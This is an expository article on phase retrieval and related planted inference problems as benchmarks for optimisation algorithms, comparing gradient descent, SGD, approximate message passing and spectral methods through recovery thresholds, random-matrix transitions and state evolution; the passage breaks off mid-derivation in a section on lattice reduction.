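# Planted inference problems as benchmarks for optimisation algorithms: phase retrieval and related models

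## Planted problems, phase retrieval and the meaning of a recovery threshold

A planted problem is a computational task in which the designer hides a known answer, called the signal, in random data, and an algorithm must find it. The signal is usually a long list of numbers. The algorithm receives only the data and searches by minimising a loss, a function that scores how badly each candidate answer fits. This is difficult because the loss also has many bad minima, which are candidates that no small change can improve but that have little or nothing to do with the signal. Researchers in statistics, statistical physics and machine learning use planted problems to compare optimisation algorithms and to understand why simple methods so often succeed despite the many bad minima.

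Gradient descent, the simplest of these methods, repeatedly moves the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, computes each step from a random part of the data. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step, and physicists call the strength of this noise the temperature. Approximate message passing (AMP) is a more specialised iterative algorithm, designed for random data and very effective on it.

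*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) treats the loss as the energy of a material and the signal as a minimum planted in its energy landscape. A cooling liquid can become an ordered crystal or a glass, which is frozen in one of a huge number of disordered arrangements. Recovering the signal corresponds to finding the crystal. A loss surface with exponentially many bad minima is called glassy because those minima correspond to the disordered arrangements.

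### The phase retrieval model

Most comparisons in this field use a problem called phase retrieval. Detectors of light and X-rays record a wave's intensity but not its phase, which has to be reconstructed to form an image of the object. Dong, Valzania and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Retrieval*, trace the problem to crystallography in the 1950s and to astronomy from the 1980s. The signal in imaging consists of complex numbers, but benchmark studies mostly use real numbers, so that only a plus or minus sign is missing. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, acknowledge that "sign retrieval" would be a more accurate name. The complex and real problems have different thresholds, so values from the imaging literature do not apply directly to real-valued benchmarks.

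The real-valued set-up, in the form that Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, use, goes as follows. The signal w* is a vector of N real numbers on the sphere of radius √N, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The designer draws M measurement vectors xᵢ, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and records the labels

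yᵢ = |xᵢ · w*| / √N.

The algorithm receives the vectors and the labels. The ratio α = M/N, the number of measurements per unknown, is the sample complexity. For a candidate w, let hᵢ = xᵢ · w / √N be the projection that w would produce. The quartic loss compares the squares of the two projections and adds up the squared differences:

L(w) = Σᵢ ¼ (hᵢ² − yᵢ²)².

Comparing squares gives a smoother loss surface than comparing absolute values, which have a kink at zero. Most studies keep w on the same sphere as the signal, so only the signal's direction is unknown.

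The loss is the same at w and −w, so both w* and −w* have zero loss, and either counts as a success. This symmetry alone rules out a convex (bowl-shaped) loss because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the point halfway between the two solutions is the zero vector, which is not a solution. The problem is hard only because the signs of the measurements are missing. If they were known, the measurements would form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly when M is at least N.

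Phase retrieval can also be seen as training a very small neural network. The measurement vectors are the inputs, a "teacher" network with weights w* produces the labels, and a "student" network of the same shape has to find those weights. This is why results on phase retrieval appear in machine learning journals under titles about neural networks.

Take N = 1,000 and α = 2. The algorithm then has 2,000 measurements for 1,000 unknowns. The natural measure of its progress is the overlap

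m = w · w* / N,

which is 1 at the signal, −1 at the mirror image and 0 for a vector at right angles to both. A random start is very nearly at right angles. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, gives the argument. Rotate the coordinates until the signal points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first entry of w divided by √N. All entries of a random vector on the sphere are statistically alike, and their mean square is 1, so the mean square of the overlap is 1/N. At N = 1,000 the typical overlap is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Physicists call the set of vectors with zero overlap the equator, and at large N practically every random start lies next to it.

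At a random start, the loss depends only weakly on the overlap m with the signal. If g is the signed projection of the signal, so that y = |g|, then h² − y² = (h − g)(h + g). When w is independent of the measurements, these two factors are independent Gaussian variables with variances 2(1 − m) and 2(1 + m), so the average of ¼(h² − y²)² is 1 − m². In the example, the total loss at a random start is about 2,000. An overlap of 0.03 lowers it by about 2, while random variation between data sets changes it by more than 100.

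The average loss, 1 − m², has no bad minima. It falls steadily from the equator to the signal on one side and to its mirror image on the other. The bad minima come from the finite amount of data. An algorithm that uses the same 2,000 measurements at every step can fit random fluctuations in them without getting any closer to the signal. More measurements bring the actual loss closer to its average, which is why α governs the difficulty.

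### Why researchers use planted problems as benchmarks

In most optimisation problems nobody knows the best answer, so it is hard to tell whether an algorithm has stopped at a good solution. In a planted problem the designer knows the hidden signal and can compute its overlap with the algorithm's estimate at every step. Without noise, the loss at the end of a run is also a reliable guide. Mignacco and colleagues use the fact that zero loss on the given measurements corresponds to zero error on new ones.

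This last property holds only with enough data. If there are fewer measurements than unknowns, some component of the signal is orthogonal to every measurement vector, and reversing that component gives a different vector of the same length with the same labels. Above the information limit, which is α = 1 for this model, only w* and −w* fit the labels in the large-N limit.

A single number, α, sets the difficulty. Dong and colleagues compare phase retrieval with ordinary linear regression. In linear regression, the solution is not unique for α below 1, and a standard calculation finds it exactly from α = 1 onwards. Phase retrieval also has a wide intermediate range of α in which the data determine the signal but a given algorithm may not find it. We can therefore rank two optimisers by how much data each needs, with everything else held fixed.

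Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, give a further reason. The best solutions in these problems are sharp and extremely rare, typically one or two points, and are surrounded by exponentially many spurious minima. They regard such a landscape as the ideal test for an optimiser because an algorithm is very unlikely to find the signal by luck. Large neural networks, by contrast, have far more parameters than their data require, and whole regions of their loss surface fit the data and generalise well.

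Finally, theorists can often solve the large-N limit. Many quantities that fluctuate between data sets at small N settle to fixed values as N grows. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) then replaces N coupled equations of motion with equations for a few functions of time. Mignacco and colleagues compared DMFT predictions for gradient descent with simulations at N = 1,000, averaged over 1,000 runs, and found very good agreement when the starting point already had a sizeable overlap. Such a check shows that a difference between two algorithms is not an accident of the particular size or step length simulated.

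Mignacco and colleagues study how the optimiser behaves, and phase retrieval is a convenient setting for observing it. They state that they are not proposing gradient descent as a competitive method for phase retrieval, since AMP already recovers the signal exactly above α = 1.13, and theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do better on such data.

### Weak recovery, strong recovery and the threshold

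An algorithm achieves weak recovery if its overlap with the signal stays away from zero as N grows. The condition on growth is essential because a random guess also has some overlap at finite N, about 0.03 at N = 1,000 and 0.001 at N = 1,000,000. An overlap of 0.03 is therefore no better than chance at the smaller size, but at the larger size it would be strong evidence that the algorithm had found information about the signal. Strong recovery means that the overlap reaches 1 or −1.

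Simulations never reach these limits exactly, so every study picks a cut-off. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, count a run as strong recovery when the absolute overlap is at least 0.99, which is an angle of about 8 degrees. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues stop a run and count it as a success when the loss falls below 10⁻⁸. Kamali and Urbani set their cut-off at a mean squared distance to the signal of 0.15, which for a vector of the right length corresponds to an overlap of about 0.93. They checked that all their algorithms reached the signal soon afterwards. That check is necessary because a run can get very close to the signal without reaching it, as gradient descent sometimes did in the simulations of Mignacco and colleagues.

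An algorithm can also achieve weak but not strong recovery over a range of α. Bonnaire and colleagues found such a range when they started gradient descent from a spectral estimate. This estimate is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, and it already has some overlap with the signal. The runs ended at an intermediate overlap below α ≈ 2.14 and reached the signal above it.

The recovery threshold is the value of α above which an algorithm recovers the signal with probability tending to 1 as N grows. Gradient descent has no single threshold, because the value also depends on the loss, the initialisation and the running time allowed.

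The choice of loss has a large effect on the threshold. For the quartic loss, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculated a threshold of 13.8 for gradient descent from a random start. Bonnaire and colleagues divided each term of the loss by a + y², with a = 1, to stop rare large labels from dominating it, and the same kind of calculation gave 6.9. Changing only the loss halved the calculated data requirement for the same task, data and algorithm.

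The starting point matters at least as much, as the value of 2.14 for the spectral start suggests. With the same loss and the same descent afterwards, the spectral start does much better than the random start.

The recovery threshold also depends on the time budget, which is easier to overlook. With unlimited time the threshold would lose its meaning, since an exhaustive search over a fine grid would find the signal at any α above 1. Studies therefore allow a number of steps that grows slowly with N. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues allowed 1,500 log₂ N steps and Bonnaire and colleagues 9,000 log₂ N, with the same step size. At N = 2,048 these budgets are 16,500 and 99,000 steps. The budgets scale with log N because the overlap starts at about 1/√N and, when conditions are favourable, grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to log N to become noticeable.

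### Estimates from success rates and recovery times

Since no simulation runs at infinite N, every threshold in the literature is an estimate. Researchers estimate it from the success rates of simulations at several sizes, from how the recovery time grows as α decreases, or by calculating the α at which the bad minima become unstable.

Success rates are the most direct way to locate the threshold. For a fixed N, the experimenter runs the algorithm many times on fresh data at each α and plots the fraction of runs that succeed. The curve climbs from 0 to 1 and gets steeper as N increases. Larger problems succeed less often than smaller ones below the threshold and more often above it, so the curves for different N should cross near the threshold.

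When Bonnaire and colleagues ran gradient descent on phase retrieval from random starts at N = 512, 1,024 and 2,048, the success-rate curves shifted to larger α as N grew and did not clearly intersect. They attribute the shift to an effect that fades only with the logarithm of N. At finite N, the overlap can grow to a useful size early in the run, before the algorithm reaches the minima that would trap it. Log N increases by only 22 percent between N = 512 and N = 2,048, and doubling it from its value at N = 512 would take N = 262,144. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues went up to N = 8,192 with the quartic loss and still saw most runs succeed before α reached about 7, far below their calculated threshold of 13.8. They said they did not know why, or whether the gap would persist at larger N.

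Because larger problems take more computing time, the number of runs fell from 125,000 at N = 32 to 500 at N = 8,192. The success rates are therefore least certain at the sizes that matter most, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points near the middle of the curve. Any run that would have succeeded after the time limit also counts as a failure.

The recovery time offers a way around some of this. As α decreases towards the threshold, an algorithm needs longer and longer to find the signal. Kamali and Urbani assume that the time τ diverges as a power law,

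τ ≈ τ₀ |α − α_c|^(−z),

and fit the three constants τ₀, α_c and z to measured times. The fitted α_c is the threshold. In their model, a relative of phase retrieval in which each label is a random quadratic function of the signal, the fit gives 2.28 for gradient descent and 1.84 for SGD that uses on average a tenth of the data at each step. The times come from DMFT equations at infinite N, so no finite-size effect blurs them.

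The weakness of this estimate is that the fit has to extrapolate to a threshold outside the range of the data. Suppose the true threshold is 2, the exponent z is 2, and the recovery time is measured at α = 3, 4 and 5. The times are in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 0.111. A power law with threshold 1.8 and exponent 2.24 gives 1 : 0.257 : 0.111, so moving the threshold by 0.2 changes only the middle value, by 3 percent. Measurements closer to the threshold would separate the two fits, but those runs take the longest. The difference between 2.28 and 1.84 is large enough to take seriously. Kamali and Urbani also report 2.26 for SGD with a fifth of the data, but a difference of 0.02 from gradient descent is too small to mean much.

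In the infinite-N equations, a random start has exactly zero overlap with the signal, and by symmetry the overlap stays at zero. Kamali and Urbani therefore begin with an overlap of 10⁻⁴. This is about what a random start would have at N = 100,000,000, but it is formally a warm start because the initial overlap does not shrink as N grows.

### The Hessian and the BBP transition

A bad minimum stops being a trap when it develops a downhill direction. The remaining method uses random matrix theory to calculate the α at which this happens.

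The Hessian is the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a given point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface along N perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. (On a sphere, one drops the radial direction.) At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. If even one becomes negative, the minimum becomes a saddle, and moving along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss. When the data are random and N is large, almost all eigenvalues lie in a continuous band called the bulk. One or a few, called outliers, may lie outside it.

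An outlier that carries information about the signal appears abruptly, at what is known as the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Ros explains it on the simplest possible example. Take a symmetric matrix J of Gaussian noise, whose off-diagonal entries have variance σ²/N, and add a rank-one "spike" of strength r in the direction of a hidden unit vector u:

A = J + r u uᵀ.

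The eigenvalues of the noise alone fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ. Adding the spike leaves this bulk unchanged but may push one eigenvalue out of it.

A number λ outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of A if r uᵀ(λ − J)⁻¹u = 1. Because u has nothing to do with the noise, the quantity uᵀ(λ − J)⁻¹u is at large N simply the average of 1/(λ − λⱼ) over the eigenvalues λⱼ of J. Call this average G(λ). For Gaussian noise it satisfies G = 1/(λ − σ²G). Setting G = 1/r, as the eigenvalue condition requires, and solving for λ gives the position of the outlier:

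λ = r + σ²/r.

Outside the bulk on the upper side, G never exceeds 1/σ, the value it takes at the edge. The condition G = 1/r therefore has a solution there only if r is greater than σ. For weaker spikes the largest eigenvalue stays at 2σ and its eigenvector is, at large N, orthogonal to u. For stronger ones the squared overlap between the eigenvector and the hidden direction is

1 − σ²/r².

With σ = 1 and r = 2, the outlier is at 2.5, well above the edge at 2, and the squared overlap is 0.75, so the overlap is about 0.87. Just past the transition, at r = 1.1, the outlier is at 2.009, barely outside the bulk, but the overlap is already 0.42. The eigenvector is therefore a much more sensitive sign of the transition than the eigenvalue.

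At finite N the transition is gradual. Ros gives its width in r as N^(−1/3), up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, the width is 0.1 at N = 1,000 and 0.01 at N = 1,000,000. The example with r = 1.1 would therefore be hard to tell from pure noise at N = 1,000.

### From the spiked matrix to an instability threshold

The Hessian of phase retrieval has a similar structure. In the quartic loss, each measurement contributes the matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ with weight 3hᵢ² − yᵢ², which is negative when the label is large and the candidate's projection is small. Measurement vectors with large labels tend to align with the signal or its mirror image, so the negative curvature is concentrated along that line. At a random start, with the loss scaled so that its average is 1 − m², the average curvature along the sphere is −2 towards the signal and 0 in every other direction. With a finite number of measurements,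 noise spreads the zero eigenvalues into a bulk. More data make the bulk narrower, and at some α the eigenvalue for the signal direction separates from it.

However, the weight 3h² − y² has no lower bound, so one very large label can produce a strongly negative curvature that has little to do with recovery. This is another reason Bonnaire and colleagues divide by a + y². The division bounds the weights from below and gives the bulk a definite lower edge, which the calculation needs.

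The start of the run is the easy case because the projections and labels are independent there. Whether gradient descent succeeds depends on the Hessian at the minima it reaches. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues identify these with the threshold states of glass physics, which are high-loss minima that are only marginally stable, meaning that the lower edge of the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum is exactly zero. If an outlier eigenvalue drops below the bulk, it is therefore negative, and its eigenvector points partly towards the signal. The minimum is then a saddle, which gradient descent can leave in the direction of the signal. The calculated threshold is the α at which this first happens.

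The calculation requires the joint distribution of projections and labels at those minima, which has to be approximated. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used the one-step version of the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of glasses, and warned that more elaborate versions might be necessary. Bonnaire and colleagues obtained the distribution in two ways for the same loss. The one-step replica calculation gave the 6.9 mentioned above, and numerical sampling of the minima gave 6.55. They expect better replica schemes to close the gap and prefer the lower value. The 5 percent difference is a fair indication of how precise these estimates are.

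It is harder to decide which minima to use. Maillard and colleagues derive the distribution from a formula for the average number of minima at each height of the loss. With a = 0.01, the highest minima on the equator become unstable at α ≈ 2.76 and the lowest only at 4.39, so the choice of minima can change the answer by more than half. Their count is also approximate, because it is an upper bound and because it is an average over data sets, in which a few untypical ones may contribute most of the minima. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, raises a more general doubt about landscape calculations when discussing packings of spheres and similar problems. He says it is difficult to argue which of the many minima are relevant for a given algorithm.

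A threshold calculated in the limit of infinite N can be correct and still fail to describe any simulation that a computer can finish, as the gap between 13.8 and 7 suggests. To test the theory anyway, Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero for 60,000 steps, so that the algorithm settled into the minima on the equator, and then removed the constraint. The success rates for different N came together at about α = 5.5, closer to the calculated 6.55 but still below it. Maillard and colleagues did the same at N = 512 with a = 0.01 and report very good agreement with the instability of the most numerous minima. Holding the overlap at zero requires knowing the signal, which is possible only because the signal is planted. These runs therefore test the calculation but do not show how gradient descent behaves at that size without the constraint.

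## Reference thresholds in phase retrieval: information limits and message passing

Gradient descent's threshold of 6.9 or 13.8 can be compared with three reference values for real-valued phase retrieval with Gaussian measurements and no noise. Below α = 0.5, no method can achieve weak recovery. The information limit for exact recovery is α = 1, and AMP's threshold for exact recovery is α ≈ 1.13. By these calculations, gradient descent from a random start needs roughly six to twelve times as much data as AMP.

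### Exact recovery with unlimited computation

The value 1 follows from counting signs. Suppose M = N and the signal's length is unknown. Each label gives the size of one projection but not its sign, so there are 2^N possible sign patterns. Each pattern gives N linear equations in N unknowns, which have exactly one solution, and all 2^N solutions reproduce the labels perfectly. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) point out in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* that the chance of picking the signal or its mirror image is therefore at most 2^(1−N), which is about 10⁻³⁰¹ for N = 1,000.

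One more measurement removes the ambiguity. Each sign pattern then gives N + 1 equations in N unknowns, and a wrong pattern has a solution only if the extra equation is consistent with the others. With Gaussian measurement vectors, this has probability zero. Knowing the signal's exact length also removes the ambiguity, because the 2^N solutions generally have different lengths. In both cases, the threshold is α = 1 at large N.

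Another threshold in the phase retrieval literature is 2 measurements per unknown, which *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) mentions for comparison. This many measurements are guaranteed to give different labels to every pair of signals at once, apart from mirror images. Between 1 and 2 measurements per unknown, some pairs share the same labels, but a randomly chosen signal almost never belongs to such a pair.

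*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves a formula for the smallest error that any method can achieve at large N. Physicists had previously derived such formulas only with the non-rigorous replica method. For phase retrieval, the formula again gives a limit of 1. If only a fraction of the signal's entries are non-zero, the limit falls to that fraction, just as it does when the signs of the measurements are available. Losing the signs therefore does not raise the information limit, but it does make recovery computationally harder.

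### How approximate message passing works

AMP alternates between an estimate v of the signal's N entries and an estimate u of the M signed projections. Let X be the matrix with rows xᵢ/√N, so that Xw* contains the signed projections gᵢ and the labels are yᵢ = |gᵢ|. In the version that Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, analyse, one iteration consists of two steps:

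uᵗ = X vᵗ − sᵗ⁻¹

vᵗ⁺¹ = Xᵀ sᵗ − cₜ vᵗ

The vector s holds one correction for each measurement. Apart from a scale factor that keeps the length of s at √N, the correction is

sᵢ ∝ (1 + ρ²) yᵢ tanh(ρ uᵢ yᵢ) − ρ uᵢ,

where ρ is the strength of the signal in the current estimate. The algorithm does not know ρ but can estimate its size from the length of u.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. At large N, each uᵢ behaves like ρgᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The label gives the size of the projection gᵢ, so only its sign is uncertain. The expected sign given uᵢ and yᵢ is tanh(ρuᵢyᵢ), which makes the best guess for gᵢ yᵢ tanh(ρuᵢyᵢ). Without the label, the best guess would be ρuᵢ/(1 + ρ²). The correction is proportional to the difference between these two guesses. For example, with ρ = 1, uᵢ = 0.5 and yᵢ = 2, the guess is 0.25 without the label and 1.52 with it. Multiplying by Xᵀ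 then turns the M corrections into a new estimate of the signal's entries.

The subtracted terms, sᵗ⁻¹ and cₜvᵗ, are the memory correction, which physicists call the Onsager term. AMP needs the Onsager term because it uses the same matrix X at every iteration. The estimate vᵗ contains Xᵀsᵗ⁻¹, so Xvᵗ contains XXᵀsᵗ⁻¹. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are |xᵢ|²/N, which are very close to 1. Without subtracting sᵗ⁻¹, AMP would count each measurement's own previous correction in full as new evidence from the other measurements. The term cₜvᵗ removes the same kind of feedback from the signal's entries. Its coefficient is the sum of the derivatives of sᵢ with respect to uᵢ, divided by N.

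With the echoes gone, the estimate takes a simple form at large N:

vᵗ ≈ ρₜ w* + Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The number ρₜ then describes the whole state of the algorithm. Normalising the estimate gives an overlap of ρₜ/√(1 + ρₜ²), so ρₜ = 1 means an overlap of 0.71, and exact recovery requires ρₜ to grow without limit.

### Where 0.5 and 1.13 come from

Researchers call the recursion for this number state evolution. Writing q for ρ², Chen and colleagues give it as qₜ₊₁ = F(qₜ), with

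F(q) = α (1 + q) [(1 + q) T(q) − q],

T(q) = E[G² tanh²(q G|G| + √q W|G|)].

Here E is an average over two independent standard Gaussian variables, G and W. G represents a signed projection, and W represents the noise in u. T(q) is the share of the projections' variance that the best guess captures, and it rises from 0 at q = 0 towards 1 as q grows.

A random start has a very small q. The argument of the tanh is then small too, and its largest part is √q W|G|. Replacing the tanh by its argument gives T(q) ≈ q E[W²] E[G⁴] = 3q, since the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. To first order,

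F(q) ≈ α (3q − q) = 2αq.

Each iteration therefore multiplies q by 2α and ρ by √(2α). The signal's share of the estimate grows if α is above 0.5 and shrinks if it is below. Mondelli and Montanari proved that this limit applies to every other method, regardless of computing time, when all directions of the signal are equally likely.

Barbier and colleagues found that AMP's starting threshold stays at 0.5 even if most of the signal's entries are zero. With one entry in ten non-zero, the data determine the signal once α reaches 0.1, but AMP does no better than a random guess until α reaches 0.5. If the signs of the measurements were available, AMP's threshold would fall towards zero as the signal became sparser.

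To find the upper threshold, consider where the recursion stops. It stops when q = F(q), and solving this equation for α gives

α = A(q) = q / ((1 + q) [(1 + q) T(q) − q]).

The curve A(q) starts at 0.5, rises to a maximum of about 1.13 at q ≈ 5.52, and then falls towards 1 as q goes to infinity. AMP starts near q = 0, and q grows until A(q) reaches α. For α between 0.5 and 1, the curve crosses the height α once. For α between 1 and 1.13, it crosses twice, and AMP stops at the first crossing. If AMP started beyond the second crossing, q would keep growing and AMP would recover the signal. The two crossings merge at α ≈ 1.13, and above this value q keeps growing even from a start near zero, so AMP recovers the signal.

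The same curve gives the information limit. When q is very large, T(q) is close enough to 1 that F(q) ≈ αq, so an estimate already very close to the signal gets closer only if α > 1.

Just below 1.13, AMP stops at q ≈ 5.52, which is an overlap of 0.92 and an angle of about 23 degrees. Just above, the overlap goes to 1. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a seed crystal is added, and between 1 and 1.13 AMP likewise needs a sufficiently warm start. Barbier and colleagues call this interval the hard phase. (They give its upper end as 1.128. Other papers round it to 1.12 or 1.13.)

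Barbier and colleagues also suggest using such thresholds to test general-purpose algorithms. In one of their examples, each label reports only whether the size of the projection exceeds a fixed value, and every entry of the signal is 1 or −1. The data determine the signal once α reaches 1, and AMP finds it once α reaches about 1.57. A neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more data and many more iterations than AMP.

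### AMP from a random start

This derivation has a gap. In the limit of infinite N, AMP with a random start never leaves q = 0. At finite N, it needs a number of iterations proportional to log N to leave zero, but the classical proofs of state evolution cover only a fixed number of iterations as N grows. Barbier and colleagues avoided this problem by giving AMP a very slightly wrong model of how the labels are generated, which breaks the symmetry between w* and −w*. Other researchers proved the thresholds for AMP started from a spectral estimate. For random starts, existing proofs for various algorithms showed that a number of samples proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for weak recovery, but they generally did not give the constant, which is needed to compare algorithms.

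Chen and colleagues closed this gap in an August 2026 paper, revised that November. They proved that AMP from a random start reaches both thresholds, 0.5 for weak recovery and 1.13 for strong recovery. Their proof divides a run of AMP into three phases.

In the first phase, the signal strength follows

ρₜ₊₁ ≈ √(2α) ρₜ + φₜ,

where φₜ is a random kick with variance 5/N. The kicks are about twice as large as the initial ρ, so they influence whether the run ends near w* or near −w* at least as much as the starting point does. Because √(2α) is greater than 1, the recursion amplifies them along with everything else. The phase ends when |ρ| is about N^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For N = 1,000,000, this is growth from 0.001 to about 0.03.

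In the second phase, the kicks are negligible and ρ grows exponentially until it reaches a size that does not depend on N, at which point weak recovery has occurred.

In the third phase, the run follows the recursion q → F(q). Between the two thresholds, it settles at the first crossing described above. When α is above 1.13, q grows by a factor of at least roughly α/1.13 per iteration, or about 6 percent at α = 1.2. The theorem guarantees any fixed accuracy, such as an overlap of 0.99, after a number of iterations proportional to log N.

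These times are short compared with the limit of tens of thousands of steps used in studies of gradient descent at N = 2,048. Excluding the kicks, growth from 0.001 to 0.1 takes 13 iterations at α = 1 and 50 at α = 0.6. Making N a hundred times larger adds only 7 iterations at α = 1. An AMP iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient descent step, since both multiply once by X and once by its transpose.

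The difficult part of the proof is showing that small errors in the memory correction do not build up over a growing number of iterations. Between the thresholds, Chen and colleagues control these errors for about N^(1/3) iterations, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on Gaussian measurements, but in simulations with measurement entries of 1 and −1, the final overlaps followed the same curve, which suggests that the thresholds hold beyond the Gaussian case.

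### The optimal spectral method

A spectral method produces an estimate in a single step. It gives each measurement a weight 𝒯(yᵢ) that depends on its label, forms the matrix

D = (1/M) Σᵢ 𝒯(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and returns the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The α at which this eigenvalue undergoes the BBP transition depends on the choice of weights. Early methods used positive weights that increased with the label, because measurement vectors with large labels tend to lie along the signal.

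Mondelli and Montanari worked out the weights that make the transition happen as early as possible. In the real case they are

𝒯(y) = (y² − 1) / (y² − 1 + √(2α)).

At α = 1, a label of 2 gets a weight of 0.68, a label of 1 gets zero, and a label of 0 gets −2.4. At α = 0.6, a label of 0 gets −10.5. The method therefore relies heavily on small labels. A measurement vector with a label near zero is almost perpendicular to the signal, and its negative weight steers the eigenvector away from that vector's direction. With these weights, the transition occurs at α = 0.5, the lowest value at which any method can work. The proof also shows that methods with only positive weights cannot reach this value.

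AMP leads to the same matrix. When ρ is small, the correction simplifies to sᵢ = dᵢuᵢ with dᵢ = (yᵢ² − 1)/√(2α), and cₜ is close to zero. If the iteration settles, the first step gives uᵢ = (Xv)ᵢ/(1 + dᵢ), and the second gives

v = Xᵀ diag(dᵢ/(1 + dᵢ)) X v.

The ratio dᵢ/(1 + dᵢ) is exactly the optimal weight 𝒯(yᵢ). In its first two phases, AMP therefore approximately computes the optimal spectral estimate, which is why it does not need a spectral start. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) proved in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models* that when labels depend on several hidden directions, the spectral method derived from AMP is also the best of its kind and begins to work at the same α as AMP.

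The spectral estimate alone does not recover the signal exactly, so it is usually used as the starting point for another algorithm, as in the gradient descent runs that succeeded above α ≈ 2.14. The optimal weights are also useful outside the Gaussian model. Mondelli and Montanari used them to reconstruct a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* from simulated diffraction patterns and obtained a good estimate at α = 4. An earlier method that discards the largest labels needed α = 12 for a similar result.

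### Complex signals and other measurement matrices

The values 0.5, 1 and 1.13 apply only to real signals and independent Gaussian measurements. In *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) calculated the thresholds for complex signals and several other types of measurement matrix. They used G-VAMP, a variant of AMP, for matrices whose entries are not independent.

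| Measurement matrix | AMP, weak recovery | Information limit, exact recovery | AMP, exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Complex Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Real, perpendicular columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Complex, perpendicular columns | 2 | 2 | 2.27 |

Going from real to complex Gaussian measurements doubles the first two thresholds. Mondelli and Montanari suggest that this is because a complex signal has twice as many unknowns for the same number of equations. The hard phase, however, narrows from 0.13 to 0.03. A benchmark with complex signals would therefore have a much smaller gap between what is possible and what AMP achieves.

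The effect of the matrix on weak recovery comes down to one formula. Let λ stand for the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/N, where Φ is the measurement matrix (with the conjugate transpose in the complex case), and let β be 1 for real and 2 for complex signals. Weak recovery by AMP begins at

α = (1 + β/2) ⟨λ⟩² / ⟨λ²⟩,

where the brackets denote averages over the eigenvalues. For a Gaussian matrix the ratio of averages is α/(1 + α), and solving for α gives β/2. The ratio can never exceed 1, and it equals 1 when all eigenvalues are the same, as they are for a matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. Such matrices are therefore the worst case for weak recovery. In the real case, the consequence is striking. Between α = 1 and α = 1.5 the data determine the signal completely, yet AMP does no better than a random guess.

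Products of Gaussian matrices have widely spread eigenvalues and behave in the opposite way. For the product of two square real Gaussian matrices, weak recovery begins at α = 0.25, and multiplying more matrices together brings the threshold arbitrarily close to zero.

Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues proved that their formula gives the smallest possible error when the matrix is Gaussian or one of certain products of Gaussian matrices. For matrices with orthogonal columns, their formula relies on the replica method rather than a proof, but it agrees well with their simulations at N of several thousand. They also tested the algorithm on a natural image of 77 by 102 pixels, with measurements taken from a Fourier transform. It recovered the image perfectly at α = 2.3 but not at 2.2, which is consistent with the calculated threshold of 2.27.

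### The conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats AMP

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a power of N. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that outperforms AMP in the hard phase and were inclined to conjecture that none exists. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues refer to the same conjecture.

Part of the evidence comes from theorems, cited by Chen and colleagues, showing that AMP is the best of a broad class of first-order methods for several estimation problems. These methods, like gradient descent, only multiply by the data matrix and apply simple functions. The theorems compare algorithms after a fixed number of iterations, so they do not rule out that a slower method could eventually do better.

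Experience with other planted problems also supports the conjecture. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys many problems in which the data determine the answer but every known efficient algorithm needs more data or a stronger signal. For many of these problems, researchers have proved that every algorithm whose output is a low-degree polynomial in the data fails in the difficult range. Such algorithms include most spectral methods. Wein stresses that these results do not prove that every efficient algorithm fails, and that the tools for such a proof do not exist.

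### The exception: lattice reduction

Taken literally, the conjecture is false for noiseless phase retrieval. Song and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm recovers the signal from N + 1 measurements, which is α = 1 at large N. They credit Andoni, Hsu, Shi and Sun with reaching the same number in 2017 using a very similar algorithm. The counterexample was therefore published before Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues referred to the conjecture in 2020.

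The algorithm uses a method from number theory called LLL, after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász. LLL finds a short nonzero vector in a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. For n given vectors, the vector it finds is at most 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest nonzero one.

For phase retrieval, the idea is to find the missing signs without first finding the signal. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so ordinary linear algebra gives numbers λᵢ for which Σ λᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with the signal gives Σ λᵢ(xᵢ · w*) = 0. Each projection equals its label times an unknown sign εᵢ, so

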